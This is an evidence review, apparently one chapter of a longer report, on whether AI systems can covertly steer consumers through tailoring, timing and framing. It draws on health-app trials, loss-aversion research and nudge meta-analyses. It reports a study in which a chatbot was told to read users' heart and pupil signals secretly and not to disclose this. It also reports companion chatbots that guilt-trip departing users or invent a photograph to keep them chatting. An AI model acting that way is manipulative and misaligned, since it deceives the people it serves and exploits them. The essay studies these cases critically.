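Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, explain why tailoring doesn't always help, even when people differ. They imagine a shop that texts its customers either "sale ends today" or a warning that few items are left. In their first example, the warning brings in more on average, 26.5 against 24.5, but richer customers spend more after the "sale ends today" message. Sending each customer the better message raises the average to 26.9. In their second example, customers' responses vary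 just as much, but tailoring adds nothing because the warning is so much better overall, 31.5 against 19.5, that practically everyone should get it.

They also applied several tailoring methods to data from two large experiments that encouraged people to get flu vaccinations, one with 22 interventions and the other with 19. Tailoring beat the best single intervention, which needs no personal data, by 4% in one experiment and 18% in the other. These are relative gains, and on the same scale the imperfect system in the film example gains about 8%. Both gains are modest, but the larger one came from the experiment with more useful information about its participants, which gives some support to the covert-steering view's claim that better data will make tailoring stronger.

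Shchetkina and Berman also found that adding more messages can reduce the gain from tailoring. A longer list may include one that works well on nearly everyone, which leaves less for tailoring to improve. Language models can produce thousands of framings, so their main effect on sales could be to help companies find a better general message.

### The same machinery with different goals

The company chooses how the loop measures success. Suppose a user has told the assistant that she wants to stay out of overdraft until payday, and the assistant has somehow learned the following about her. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that each extra sale would push her into overdraft.

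| Action | Subscribes | Subscribes and is still glad in three months | Stays out of overdraft until payday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send no offer | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| Thursday night, "33p a day" | 12% | 4% | 80% |
| Saturday morning, "£9.99 a month" | 8% | 6% | 84% |

The assistant can act differently depending on what the company rewards, even with the same data, estimate of the user's state and learning method. If the company rewards sales, the assistant will send the Thursday message. If it rewards subscriptions that people are still glad to have, the assistant will wait until Saturday. If it rewards progress toward the user's stated goal, the assistant will leave her alone.

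Some of these goals are harder to learn from than others, however. A sale shows up within days, while satisfaction takes months to measure and many people won't answer the survey. Even sales can be too sparse and noisy to learn from, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted the method developers use to train chatbots on human ratings, replacing the ratings with clicks on past adverts, though they would have preferred to use purchases. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those given the resulting model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those given a model trained to imitate good adverts. The model wrote for each advertiser's whole audience, so this gain too came from wording that worked better across the audience.

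Clicks are an imperfect substitute because they can reward the wrong details. Bie and colleagues noticed that celebrities' names and specific numbers attract clicks whether or not they belong in the notification. They found that a language model trained directly to get clicks may start to invent such details, so they used the click model to choose between finished messages and not to train the language model.

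A system can use other measures as well as clicks. *HGenPush* (2026), on another notification system at Kuaishou, compared a version built around clicks alone with one that had an extra module. With the module, people forwarded videos 7.6% more often and were 0.9% more likely to watch them to the end. These are still measures of use, and someone can watch a video to the end and later regret it.

The AFM wants financial firms to first ask what they are optimising for, and says they should not put their commercial interests before the customer's. It also warns about effects the algorithm doesn't measure, such as those on a customer's long-term finances. The film company's assistant has access to her bank alerts, but unless someone penalises it for overdrafts, it will use the alerts only to time a sale.

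## Can a system find the moment when someone will say yes?

The best public evidence about timing comes from health apps, many of which try to get people to walk more. Researchers call such an app a *just-in-time adaptive intervention* if it uses phone or sensor data to decide when to send support. Like the film company, the designers of these apps have to catch people at a moment when they will respond, but they are much more likely to publish what they find.

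### A coin toss for every prompt

An ordinary trial assigns each person once, either to the app or to a comparison group. That can show whether the app works, but very little about whether a message works better at three in the afternoon than at eight in the evening. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues therefore proposed the *micro-randomised trial*, in which the app chooses at random whether to send a message each time it could send one. One reason they gave was that theories of behaviour are rarely detailed enough to predict exactly when a message should arrive.

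Kramer, Künzler and colleagues (2019) explain in *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App* that the repeated coin tosses let researchers estimate the average short-term effect of a message, see how that effect changes over the weeks, and find out which circumstances make it larger or smaller. Each person sometimes gets the message and sometimes doesn't, so an unusually energetic participant appears on both sides of the comparison. The method measures uplift, the difference an offer makes, at one moment after another.

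Researchers tested HeartSteps, a walking app, in a trial of this kind with 44 adults over six weeks. Up to five times a day, at moments the participants had picked, the app either sent a suggestion or didn't, at random. The researchers then counted steps over the next 30 minutes. People took about 253 steps without a suggestion and 35 more with one, an increase of 14% that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Suggestions to go for a walk added 59 steps, or 24%. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect.

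Thirty-five steps is about 20 seconds of walking. At the start of the trial, however, the average suggestion added 167 steps, and a suggestion to walk added 271, more than doubling the usual count. Both effects shrank over the following weeks. The effect also shrank in *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a micro-randomised trial with students, although the gain itself was statistically uncertain there.

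Novelty may explain much of the early effect. If so, the decline matters more to an app that needs daily responses than to a film company that needs someone to say yes only once. But the decline would also limit a hypernudge, which depends on repeated attempts.

The HeartSteps trial shows that a prompt at a convenient time can change what people do in the next half hour. Participants had chosen the times themselves, and the trial randomized only whether they received a suggestion, so it doesn't show that software can find a better time than people would choose.

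### Getting a reply

Kramer and colleagues described a trial of Ally, a chatbot that gave customers of a Swiss health insurer a daily step goal. Ally sent its daytime messages at random points within set hours so that the researchers could observe people in many situations. Künzler, Mishra and colleagues, in *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions* (2019), analysed the replies of 189 participants. They took a reply within ten minutes as a sign that the person had been receptive when the message arrived. iPhone users eventually answered 72% of the messages that opened a conversation, but only 21% within ten minutes. For Android users the figures were 81% and 25%.

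People were more likely to reply quickly if they were using their phone when the message came, or had switched it on repeatedly in the previous few minutes. iPhone users replied more when they were walking than when the phone was still, perhaps because a still phone is often lying on a table. People sent fewer quick replies when their phone was fully charged, presumably because they had left it plugged in somewhere. Older people replied faster, as did people who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood.

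Most of these signals show whether someone is holding the phone. That is useful to a seller, who can still learn very little from it about whether the person is tired, worried or short of money.

Time of day also predicted replies. iPhone users were most likely to reply quickly between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. and least likely to do so in the evening. But Ally set the step goal in the morning, checked on progress during the day and announced the result at 8 p.m. Every conversation opened with a plain greeting, but regular users had probably learned that the 8 p.m. one was about their result. It is therefore hard to tell whether they were less likely to reply quickly in the evening because of the hour or because they didn't want to hear the result.

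Mishra, Künzler and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment*, went on to let software choose the moment. They gave a new version of Ally to 83 iPhone users for three weeks. For each message, the app randomly picked one of three methods:

- send the message at a random time;
- wait for a moment that looked good to a model trained on earlier Ally users;
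- wait for a moment that looked good to a model that also learned from this participant's own replies.

People replied within ten minutes to 28.4% of messages sent at random times and to about 39% of those timed by the shared model, a gain of 10.8 percentage points. Later papers often describe this as a 40% improvement, which is a relative figure. The relative gain was 38% overall and more than 40% among the more active participants.

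The personal model gained only 4.4 points, which could easily have been chance. It seemed to improve as the study went on, although the trend in quick replies could also have been chance. It had little data to learn from, since each participant got only two or three messages a day, and a software bug stopped it from running for some of them. So over these three weeks, most of the benefit came from things people have in common, such as replying more when they are already holding their phone. This fits the small-gains view better than the covert-steering view.

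The comparison probably makes the shared model look somewhat better than it is. If a model found no good moment within half an hour, the app sent the message anyway, and the researchers counted it as one sent at random. They argue that half an hour after a random time is still a random time. But these messages went out only after the model had found no good moment for 30 minutes, so people may have been unusually unlikely to answer them. Counting them as random would lower the random group's score instead of the model's.

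Other results are mixed. Mishra and colleagues discuss Morrison and colleagues' earlier trial of a stress-management app, in which notifications timed by sensors did no better than ordinary daily ones. They suspect that the trial's models had too little data and relied on the wrong signals. They also cite a much larger test, with over 680,000 users, in which sending notifications during breaks between activities cut response times by up to 49%. On balance, software can probably get people to look at a message sooner, but that doesn't mean it can get them to do what the message asks.

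### From a reply to a yes

Mishra and colleagues counted replies to a greeting, such as "Good morning" followed by the participant's name. Ally made its suggestion only afterwards, and the researchers did not test whether better timing led to more walking.

Künzler and colleagues found that people were more likely to reach their step goal on days when they replied to more messages. People who reached their goal also replied more the next day. Replying may help people walk more, walking may make them more willing to reply, or a good day may make both more likely. The researchers suspect that replying and walking reinforce each other, but say their data can't establish what caused what.

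*Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (Sahu, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to distinguishing whether people answer a prompt from whether they agree to what it suggests. For two weeks, an app prompted 70 students at five minutes to every hour, from morning until evening. Students who tapped the prompt reported what they were doing and whether they were with anyone. The app then suggested a small task, such as a short walk or a call to a loved one, and asked whether they would do it at that moment. They could answer yes, no, or yes but not right now.

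The third answer matters because someone in a lecture may be willing to phone her mother but unable to. Students were most receptive in the evening, and more willing to do the tasks while walking or eating. But they only said whether they would do a task, and nobody checked whether they did it. The app used Thompson sampling, the bandit method described earlier, to choose which task to suggest, but the hours were fixed, so the algorithm had no control over when to suggest it.

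The evening was therefore the best time for these Indian students and the worst for Ally's iPhone users in Switzerland. The two groups differed in age, country and what the app prompted them to do, and any of these could explain the difference. A film company that chose its hour based on either study could easily get it wrong.

Asking people about their routines may help a system time its offers, but people aren't always receptive when they're free. In *Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026), 16 people described their day to a voice assistant built on the language model GPT-4o. The assistant turned their accounts into a map of commitments and free time, but often failed to account for how much energy people had and whether they would feel like doing anything when they were free. Such a system could treat an hour on the sofa after work as an ideal time to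 contact someone who doesn't want to be disturbed.

A moment when someone is receptive may also be quite different from one when they are vulnerable. King, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning*, gave 45 healthy young adults wearable sensors and ten short mood surveys a day for ten days. They then modelled what would happen if software sent surveys only when it expected an answer. The surveys would have reached people in slightly better moods, with negative feeling just over 3 points lower on a scale from 13 to 91. The researchers had to estimate people's moods whenever they didn't respond, and did not test the system live.

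If that result holds up, software that looks for quick replies will tend to avoid people at their lowest. On the covert-steering view, offers succeed when people are weak. That may be true, but a system would have to learn it from purchases, because replies could lead it in the opposite direction.

Even in health, few studies address timing directly. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* (Hsu, Whelan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of just-in-time programmes. Most (71%) aimed to test whether a programme was practical and whether people liked it. Sixteen aimed to test whether it worked, and only one had the timing of delivery as its main purpose.

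These studies might underestimate how much timing can help a seller. A walk takes effort, so someone who replies cheerfully to a chatbot may still not go for one. A film subscription takes one tap, which leaves much less time to lose interest after replying. But the studies might also overestimate the effect, because a subscription costs money and people who download a walking app already want to walk more.

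### Duolingo's reminders

Duolingo, the language-learning company, has far more data than any of these researchers. Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described its reminder system in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (2020). The app sends millions of reminders a day to people who haven't yet practised, and a bandit algorithm learns which reminders get them to practise.

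An ordinary bandit algorithm is unsuitable for choosing reminders, for two reasons. First, some reminders suit only certain people. A message praising a long run of daily practice is useless to someone who practised once last week. The modified algorithm treats such messages as "sleeping", which means it can't choose them until the person qualifies. Second, reminders lose their force when repeated, so the algorithm lowers a message's score after sending it and lets the score recover over the following days.

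The algorithm raised the number of people who used Duolingo each day by 0.5% and the share of new users who kept coming back by 2%, compared with a strong earlier system. Both are relative gains. The effect on any one person is small, but it is valuable to a company of Duolingo's size.

Duolingo's algorithm chose the wording of the reminders, so this doesn't prove that companies can find the right moment. Timing was a factor mainly in the gap before a message was repeated, which fits the way the effect of HeartSteps faded. Duolingo was also reminding people to do something they had signed up for, so its results are better evidence about keeping people's attention than about selling them something they hadn't wanted.

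### Do people have weak hours?

A more ambitious idea is that each person has "cognitive rhythms", daily ups and downs in alertness, self-control and appetite for risk. If a system could predict them, it could make its offer at the low point. The film company's Thursday-night offer relies on this idea.

The most famous evidence for this idea comes from a study of Israeli parole boards, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, whose day had two breaks for food. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that judges who have made many decisions in a row fall back on the easiest one, leaving the prisoner where he is.

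But the prisoners did not come before the judges in random order. In a reply published the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard wrote that the boards tried to finish with one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Those prisoners were less likely to win parole at any hour. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they took legal representation into account.

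In *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016), Andreas Glöckner identified another problem. Favourable rulings took longer than rejections, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before lunch, rejections will pile up at the end of the session even if no judge is tired or hungry. His simulations showed that such planning could produce a good part of the decline in favourable rulings. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued that the effect was too large to be plausible, because if hunger affected people's minds this strongly, ordinary life would break down every day shortly before noon.

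The theory behind the judge study has also held up poorly. *Ego depletion* is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In a well-known 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and told some of them to eat only radishes. The radish eaters later gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for students who had been allowed to eat the biscuits. Hundreds of studies followed, and most seemed to support the idea.

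Many laboratories then jointly ran the same experiment, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), by Martin Hagger and colleagues, reported an effect of 0.04 of a standard deviation across 23 laboratories and 2,141 people, too small to distinguish from zero. Defenders of the theory replied that the task had not been tiring enough. Kathleen Vohs, who had helped develop the theory, led a second attempt using procedures its supporters considered suitable. In 2021 her team reported an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. A third project, with 12 laboratories, found a small but detectable effect of about 0.10.

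So a seller should not expect a hard day of decisions to leave customers unable to resist an offer by evening, but some of the broader idea still holds.

Doctors seem to take the easy option more often as a clinic session goes on. In *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (2014), Jeffrey Linder and colleagues studied nearly 22,000 visits for coughs, colds and similar infections. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were about 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. The change is far smaller than in the parole study, and sicker patients may have come at different hours, which could explain part of the rise.

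People also decide differently over the day, though not always worse. In *Time to Decide* (2017), María Juliana Leone and colleagues found that online chess players made slower, more accurate moves in the morning and faster, less accurate ones later on, but performed about equally well overall. A seller might still benefit from reaching people when they decide quickly, even if they don't decide badly then.

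A person's *chronotype*, whether she is a morning or an evening type, may also matter. In *Stereotypes as Judgmental Heuristics* (1990), Galen Bodenhausen found that morning types relied more on stereotypes in the evening, and evening types in the morning. This suggests that people's judgment is weakest at different times of day. But the experiments were small, and they tested judgments about other people rather than responses to offers.

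The evidence on serious sleep loss is better. Going without sleep reliably causes lapses in attention and may change how people approach risk. Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues, in *Sleep Deprivation Biases the Neural Mechanisms Underlying Economic Preferences* (2011), gave volunteers a series of gambles after a normal night and after a night with no sleep. After the sleepless night, the volunteers paid less attention to limiting losses and more to increasing gains. It was a small laboratory study, and missing a whole night is much worse than sleeping for five hours.

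None of these studies measured whether people accept more offers at hours when they are more vulnerable. A company could still use a bandit algorithm to find a good hour without knowing why it works. But the effects that have held up are small, so there is little reason to expect a large gain from timing, at least among people with ordinary tiredness.

### Reading the body

The time of day and last night's sleep are rough guides to someone's state. A watch or headset can record their body's reactions while they talk to the system. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could use such reactions to persuade people.

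In one experiment, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and held four spoken conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo, an older language model. Each conversation lasted six to eight minutes, and the chatbot argued against one of the participant's opinions on a subject such as education or social media. In two of the conversations, the model also received measures of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest exchange. It had instructions to infer the participant's state from these measures, choose a suitable tone, and not mention the signals. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations.

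The researchers told people about the sensing halfway through. In the two conversations before that, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 2.33 out of 7 without the signals and 3.75 with them. The 1.42-point gain is large, but 3.75 is still slightly below the middle of the scale.

Across all four conversations, people's opinions also shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%), compared with 12 of 46 without it (26%). Sensing was associated with an average extra shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, though the plausible range was wide (0.06 to 1.07). These figures combine the conversations before and after the disclosure, so they don't measure the effect of hidden sensing alone.

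After the disclosure, the chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, a gap small enough to be chance. Ratings had been edging upwards until then and fell sharply at the halfway point, so gradual boredom doesn't explain the drop well. But the disclosure always came at the same place in the session, so something else about the second half may have been responsible. The researchers found no clear change in how far opinions moved. Learning about the sensing may have made people think less of the chatbot without making them much harder to persuade. The disclosure also didn't help them see the sensing at work. One participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

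The bigger problem is that turning off the sensing removed both the body signals and the instruction to infer the user's state and adapt to it. In a pilot test, judges noticed emotional adaptation in almost all replies written with both, in 15% of those written with the instruction alone, and in 3% of those written with the data alone. The combination clearly changed what the model wrote, but it is unknown whether the heartbeat data had to come from that particular user. A simple way to find out would be to give the model the same instruction with a recording of somebody else's heart.

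The chatbot may simply have become more assertive. When sensing was on, about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it was off, and conversations were a little shorter. If people find plain statements more persuasive than repeated questions, a chatbot could ask everyone fewer questions without measuring anyone's pulse.

The study is probably the most direct evidence so far that a system can influence someone more when it secretly reads signals from their body. But it involved only 24 people, recruited through a university, and the chatbot argued about opinions. The chatbot also used the signals to decide how to argue, so the experiment doesn't show that a system could use them to decide when to make an offer.

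### When someone says goodbye

A system can find some useful moments without sensors, because people announce them. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied one in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). Companion apps such as Replika offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Many users say goodbye before they leave, which gives a company that wants them to stay a last chance to change their minds.

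The researchers examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. The chatbots answered more than a third of them with an emotional appeal. Some appeals made the user feel guilty for leaving or ignored the goodbye. Others offered something the user would miss by leaving, such as a photograph the chatbot claimed to have just taken. One of the six apps, designed to support wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so they aren't an unavoidable result of building a chatbot that people like.

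De Freitas and colleagues then compared such emotional appeals with an ordinary goodbye in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The appeals produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the farewell, though people who have said goodbye normally send very little. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. The appeals also made them more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

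This is better evidence that timing matters than most of the health research, because the chatbot reacted to something the user was doing and her behaviour changed at once. But the tactic depends little on a psychological model of the individual, since anyone's goodbye can trigger it and every user can get the same hint about a photograph. The user also only sent a few more messages, which took some time, and the experiments do not show that she would have bought anything.

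### The missing trial

What nobody seems to have published is a trial that randomises the timing of a real offer and then follows what people buy and whether they regret it. The film company could run one with the technology it already has. It would keep the price and the wording the same and assign customers at random to four groups:

1. People in the first group get no offer.
2. People in the second get it at a random hour.
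3. People in the third get it at the hour that works best for customers in general.
4. People in the fourth get it when a model of them as individuals predicts that they are most likely to be swayed.

The comparison between the third and fourth groups matters most. Doing better than a random hour is fairly easy, since some random hours fall when people are driving or asleep.

A micro-randomised trial wouldn't work well here, because a person can take a walk every day but can subscribe only once. The company would have to randomise people instead. If 2% of the third group and 2.5% of the fourth subscribed within a week, it would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To avoid repeating the weakness in the Ally experiment, the company should also count everyone in the group to which it assigned them, even if the model never found a good moment.

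Three months later, the company would ask buyers whether they were glad they had subscribed, and check who had cancelled or asked for a refund. It could then compare regretted subscriptions per thousand people in each group. If the best common hour did as well as the personal model, the small-gains view would be right about timing. If the model sold more subscriptions and people were happy with the extra ones, that would support the tailored-help view. If people regretted most of the extra subscriptions, that would be the strongest evidence for the covert-steering view.

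## Does a framing fitted to one person's response to risk work better?

Suppose the film company takes $5 off the first month for anyone who subscribes tonight. Its assistant could tell a user that she will save $5 by subscribing now, or that she will lose her $5 discount by waiting. Both messages describe the same offer. On the covert-steering view, the assistant will sell more if it learns which message works better on each user. On the small-gains view, the same message will work better on nearly everyone.

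### The disease problem

In the most famous demonstration of framing, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the sure option.

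Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure option.

The result has held up well. An earlier report by Tversky and Kahneman (1980), *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice*, found an even wider gap, 76% against 13%. The psychologist David Mandel later suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would mean the two versions are not equivalent. In *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) reran the problem with more precise wording and still found the effect. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability*,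 and found the effect again at roughly half its original size.

Each student saw only one version, so the experiment can't show which students the wording swayed. The percentages imply that at least half of the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other version, but up to half might have chosen the same programme either way. A company that wants to fit its wording to individuals needs to know which group each person belongs to.

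### What prospect theory predicts

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, such as what they have now. If a choice leads to outcome x with probability p and outcome y with probability q, its overall value is

π(p) × v(x) + π(q) × v(y)

Here v is how good or bad an outcome feels, and π is the weight that a person gives to a probability. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on v for a typical person:

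v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −λ × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent means that each extra dollar or life counts for a little less than the one before. The Greek letter λ (lambda) measures *loss aversion*, or how much more strongly a person feels a loss than an equal gain. They estimated λ at 2.25.

The exponent is enough to explain the disease problem. Saving 200 people has about 38% of the value of saving 600, which is more than a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth, so the sure option looks better. But 400 deaths feel about 70% as bad as 600, which is worse than a two-in-three chance of 600, so now the gamble looks better. (This leaves out the probability weights.)

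Loss aversion doesn't affect how people rank the programmes, because each version describes all its outcomes as gains or all of them as losses. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is absent from the gain version and multiplies every outcome equally in the loss version, so changing it from 1 to 5 would leave the ranking the same. A company that measured a customer's loss aversion perfectly still couldn't use it to predict her response to this, the best-known framing effect.

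The same goes for "33p a day" and "£9.99 a month". Both describe a payment, which is a loss, so a very loss-averse user will dislike both more than other people do. The company may learn from this that she is a poor prospect, but not which price to quote. Prospect theory also gives a reason to avoid the daily price. If she felt thirty separate losses of 33p, they would hurt about 50% more in total than a single loss of £9.99. The daily price can work only if she thinks about one day's payment and compares it with something trivial, like a biscuit.

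### Two people and a $5 loss

Loss aversion does matter when one message describes a gain and the other describes a loss, as with the $5 discount. Take two users, one with a λ of 1.2 and one with a λ of 2.25, and add a third with a λ of 0.8:

| Loss aversion (λ) | Value of gaining $5 | Value of losing $5 | Message with more pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.1 | −3.3 | "Save $5" |
| 1.2 | 4.1 | −4.9 | "Don't lose $5" |
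| 2.25 | 4.1 | −9.3 | "Don't lose $5" |

The threat of losing the discount weighs 20% more than the promise of saving $5 for the user with a λ of 1.2, and 125% more for the user with a λ of 2.25.

But they move both users in the same direction, so the company should warn both about losing the discount, and it can do so without knowing anything about either of them. By the value-of-tailoring formula given earlier, fitting the message helps only if some people, like the user with a λ of 0.8, respond more to the promise of a gain than to a warning about a loss.

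The calculation also assumes that the user already thinks of the discount as hers. If she doesn't, missing it only means going without a gain, and the warning may seem silly to her. Tversky and Kahneman called the theory approximate and wrote that it describes some people's preferences badly.

### How people differ, and whether software can tell

Whether fitting can work therefore depends a lot on how many people have a λ below 1. The averages suggest there might not be many. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. The blog Healthcare Economist (2024) lists lower figures from two other reviews, 1.31 for 17 studies of gambles and between 1.49 and 1.73 for 33 studies of how consumers choose brands. The brand figures are probably the most relevant to a film subscription, and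 they are well below the classic estimate of 2.25.

But an average can hide large differences between people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (2025), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues measured loss aversion in three representative surveys of Americans, 3,000 people in all, using choices with real money at stake. They report that around half were "loss tolerant", meaning they would accept gambles that lose money on average. Experts had predicted that 70–90% would be loss averse, as earlier studies had found, mostly with students and other laboratory volunteers.

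This lends some support to the covert-steering view. If half the population cares more about gains than losses, a single message may not be the best one for everybody. But people made these choices about gambles, and someone who accepts bad bets may not respond better to a message about savings.

The company would also need to know which half a customer belongs to. Chapman and colleagues found that attitudes to losses were about as stable over time as attitudes to risk in general, and better at predicting behaviour outside the survey. Loss-tolerant people were more likely to report financial shocks and recent gambling, and to report holding a larger share of their assets in stocks. An assistant with access to a customer's bank alerts could detect some of this without asking.

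Other research on measuring attitudes to risk is less encouraging. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 different measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them six months later. A general appetite for risk, estimated mostly from what people said about themselves, was quite stable and related to real habits such as smoking. But people's answers agreed only weakly with how they behaved in games played for money. In 2025, Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues reviewed 358 measures and also found that self-reports were more stable than behavioural tasks, and that different measures agreed poorly with one another.

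A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a company sorts customers into two equal halves using an imperfect measure, and the measure has a correlation of r with the trait that really decides which message works. If both follow a bell curve, the company will put a customer in the correct half with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A measure with a correlation of 0.7 sorts about 75% of customers correctly, while one with a correlation of 0.2 sorts only 56% correctly. In the earlier example of the two groups of film users, the company had to sort more than about 58% correctly for fitted messages to sell more than sending everyone the gain framing. Using the weaker measure would therefore lose the company sales, while using the stronger one would raise conversions from 9% to about 10%.

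The example may make sorting mistakes matter more than they would in reality, because it divides people into two sharply different groups. Many people may have a λ close to 1. The company will often sort them wrongly, but either message would work about equally well on them.

### How much does presentation move anyone?

The effect of ordinary nudges is a baseline for judging what fitting a framing to one person adds. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 450 results from over 200 studies and estimated an average effect of 0.45 of a standard deviation, later corrected to 0.43. Changing the structure of a choice, such as its default, had a larger effect than changing how the options were described.

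Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, so the average effect in published studies is too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of how results go unpublished. The average effect size fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

The paper's title is easy to misread, because the evidence on nudges as a whole was undecided. The data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. The evidence was much clearer for nudges that work through information, the category closest to rewording an offer. Their average effect fell from 0.25 to 0.00, and the data favoured no average effect by about 34 to 1. Nudges about money did just as badly, which is a reason to doubt that describing a subscription's price differently would help sell it.

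The argument continued in September 2026, when Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objected to treating the corrected average as the answer. The blog pointed out that 91% of the results were positive. The models reach an average near zero partly by assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies many negative effects that nobody published. But the same data could also arise if most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. Replication Index estimated that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly.

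The objection is good, and Maier and colleagues also found that some nudges may work much better than others. But that doesn't show that people respond differently to the same nudge. If larger portions make everyone eat more and a leaflet about vitamins does nothing for anyone, the average will understate the effect of larger portions, but a cafeteria will still have no reason to study its customers one by one.

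*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) avoided the problem of missing studies by using the complete records of two American "nudge units", which test nudges for government. The records covered 126 trials with over 23 million people. The nudges were mostly letters and emails that simplified something, reminded people of it, or told them what others did. On average, they raised the share of people who did what the message asked by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. Nudges published in academic journals had raised it by an average of 8.7 points.

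Much of that gap seems to come from which studies get published. A typical academic trial had 484 people in each group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, while a typical nudge-unit trial had about 10,000 and could detect effects as small as 0.8 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials with no significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being written up and published. The nudges also differed, in that academics more often spoke to people face to face and the government teams could rarely change a default.

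So 1.4 points is a reasonable guess at the effect of a decent generic message in ordinary life. If fitting the wording to the person doubled that effect, it would add another 1.4 points. This would be worth a lot to a company with millions of users, but any one user would probably do the same thing whichever message she got.

A wider review by Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, supports this. It pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other methods, and found an average effect of 0.17 of a standard deviation before correcting for publication bias and 0.06 afterwards. The true effects varied about twice as much as that average, and the researchers couldn't explain most of the variation.

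### What fitting adds

The best sign that fitting might work would be a crossover, in which a gain framing works better on some people and a loss framing works better on others. Traci Mann, David Sherman and John Updegraff reported one in *Dispositional Motivations and Message Framing* (2004). They gave 63 students an article about flossing that stressed either its benefits or the harm of not flossing. Students who were generally more motivated by rewards reported flossing more after reading about the benefits, and those more concerned with avoiding bad outcomes reported flossing more after reading about the harm. But the sample was very small, and Song and colleagues later found little sign of a similar pattern in ratings of messages about walking.

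Eyal Peer and colleagues (2020) tested fitted nudges more directly in *Nudge Me Right*. To get people to choose stronger passwords, they used questionnaires about how people make decisions to predict which of several nudges would work best on each person. In two large online studies, fitting the nudge made it up to four times as effective as giving everyone the same one, though the fourfold figure comes from the most favourable comparison. The participants had also answered questions about themselves, which most customers won't do for a film company, and a stronger password costs no money and takes only a little effort.

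The best-known test with real adverts used personality instead of attitudes to risk. Sandra Matz and colleagues ran three Facebook campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people, described in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). Facebook didn't let them target personality traits directly, so they chose people who had liked pages popular with, for example, extraverts. They reported up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases when the advert matched the audience's personality.

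That 50% came from a campaign for a beauty retailer, which led to 390 purchases among about three million people. It also came from comparing matched adverts with mismatched ones, which makes fitting look better than it is, because no company would mismatch its messages on purpose. In the earlier example of the film company, perfectly matched messages convert 11.5% of users, about twice the 5.5% that perfectly mismatched ones convert. The company's real alternative is to send everyone the gain framing, which converts 9%.

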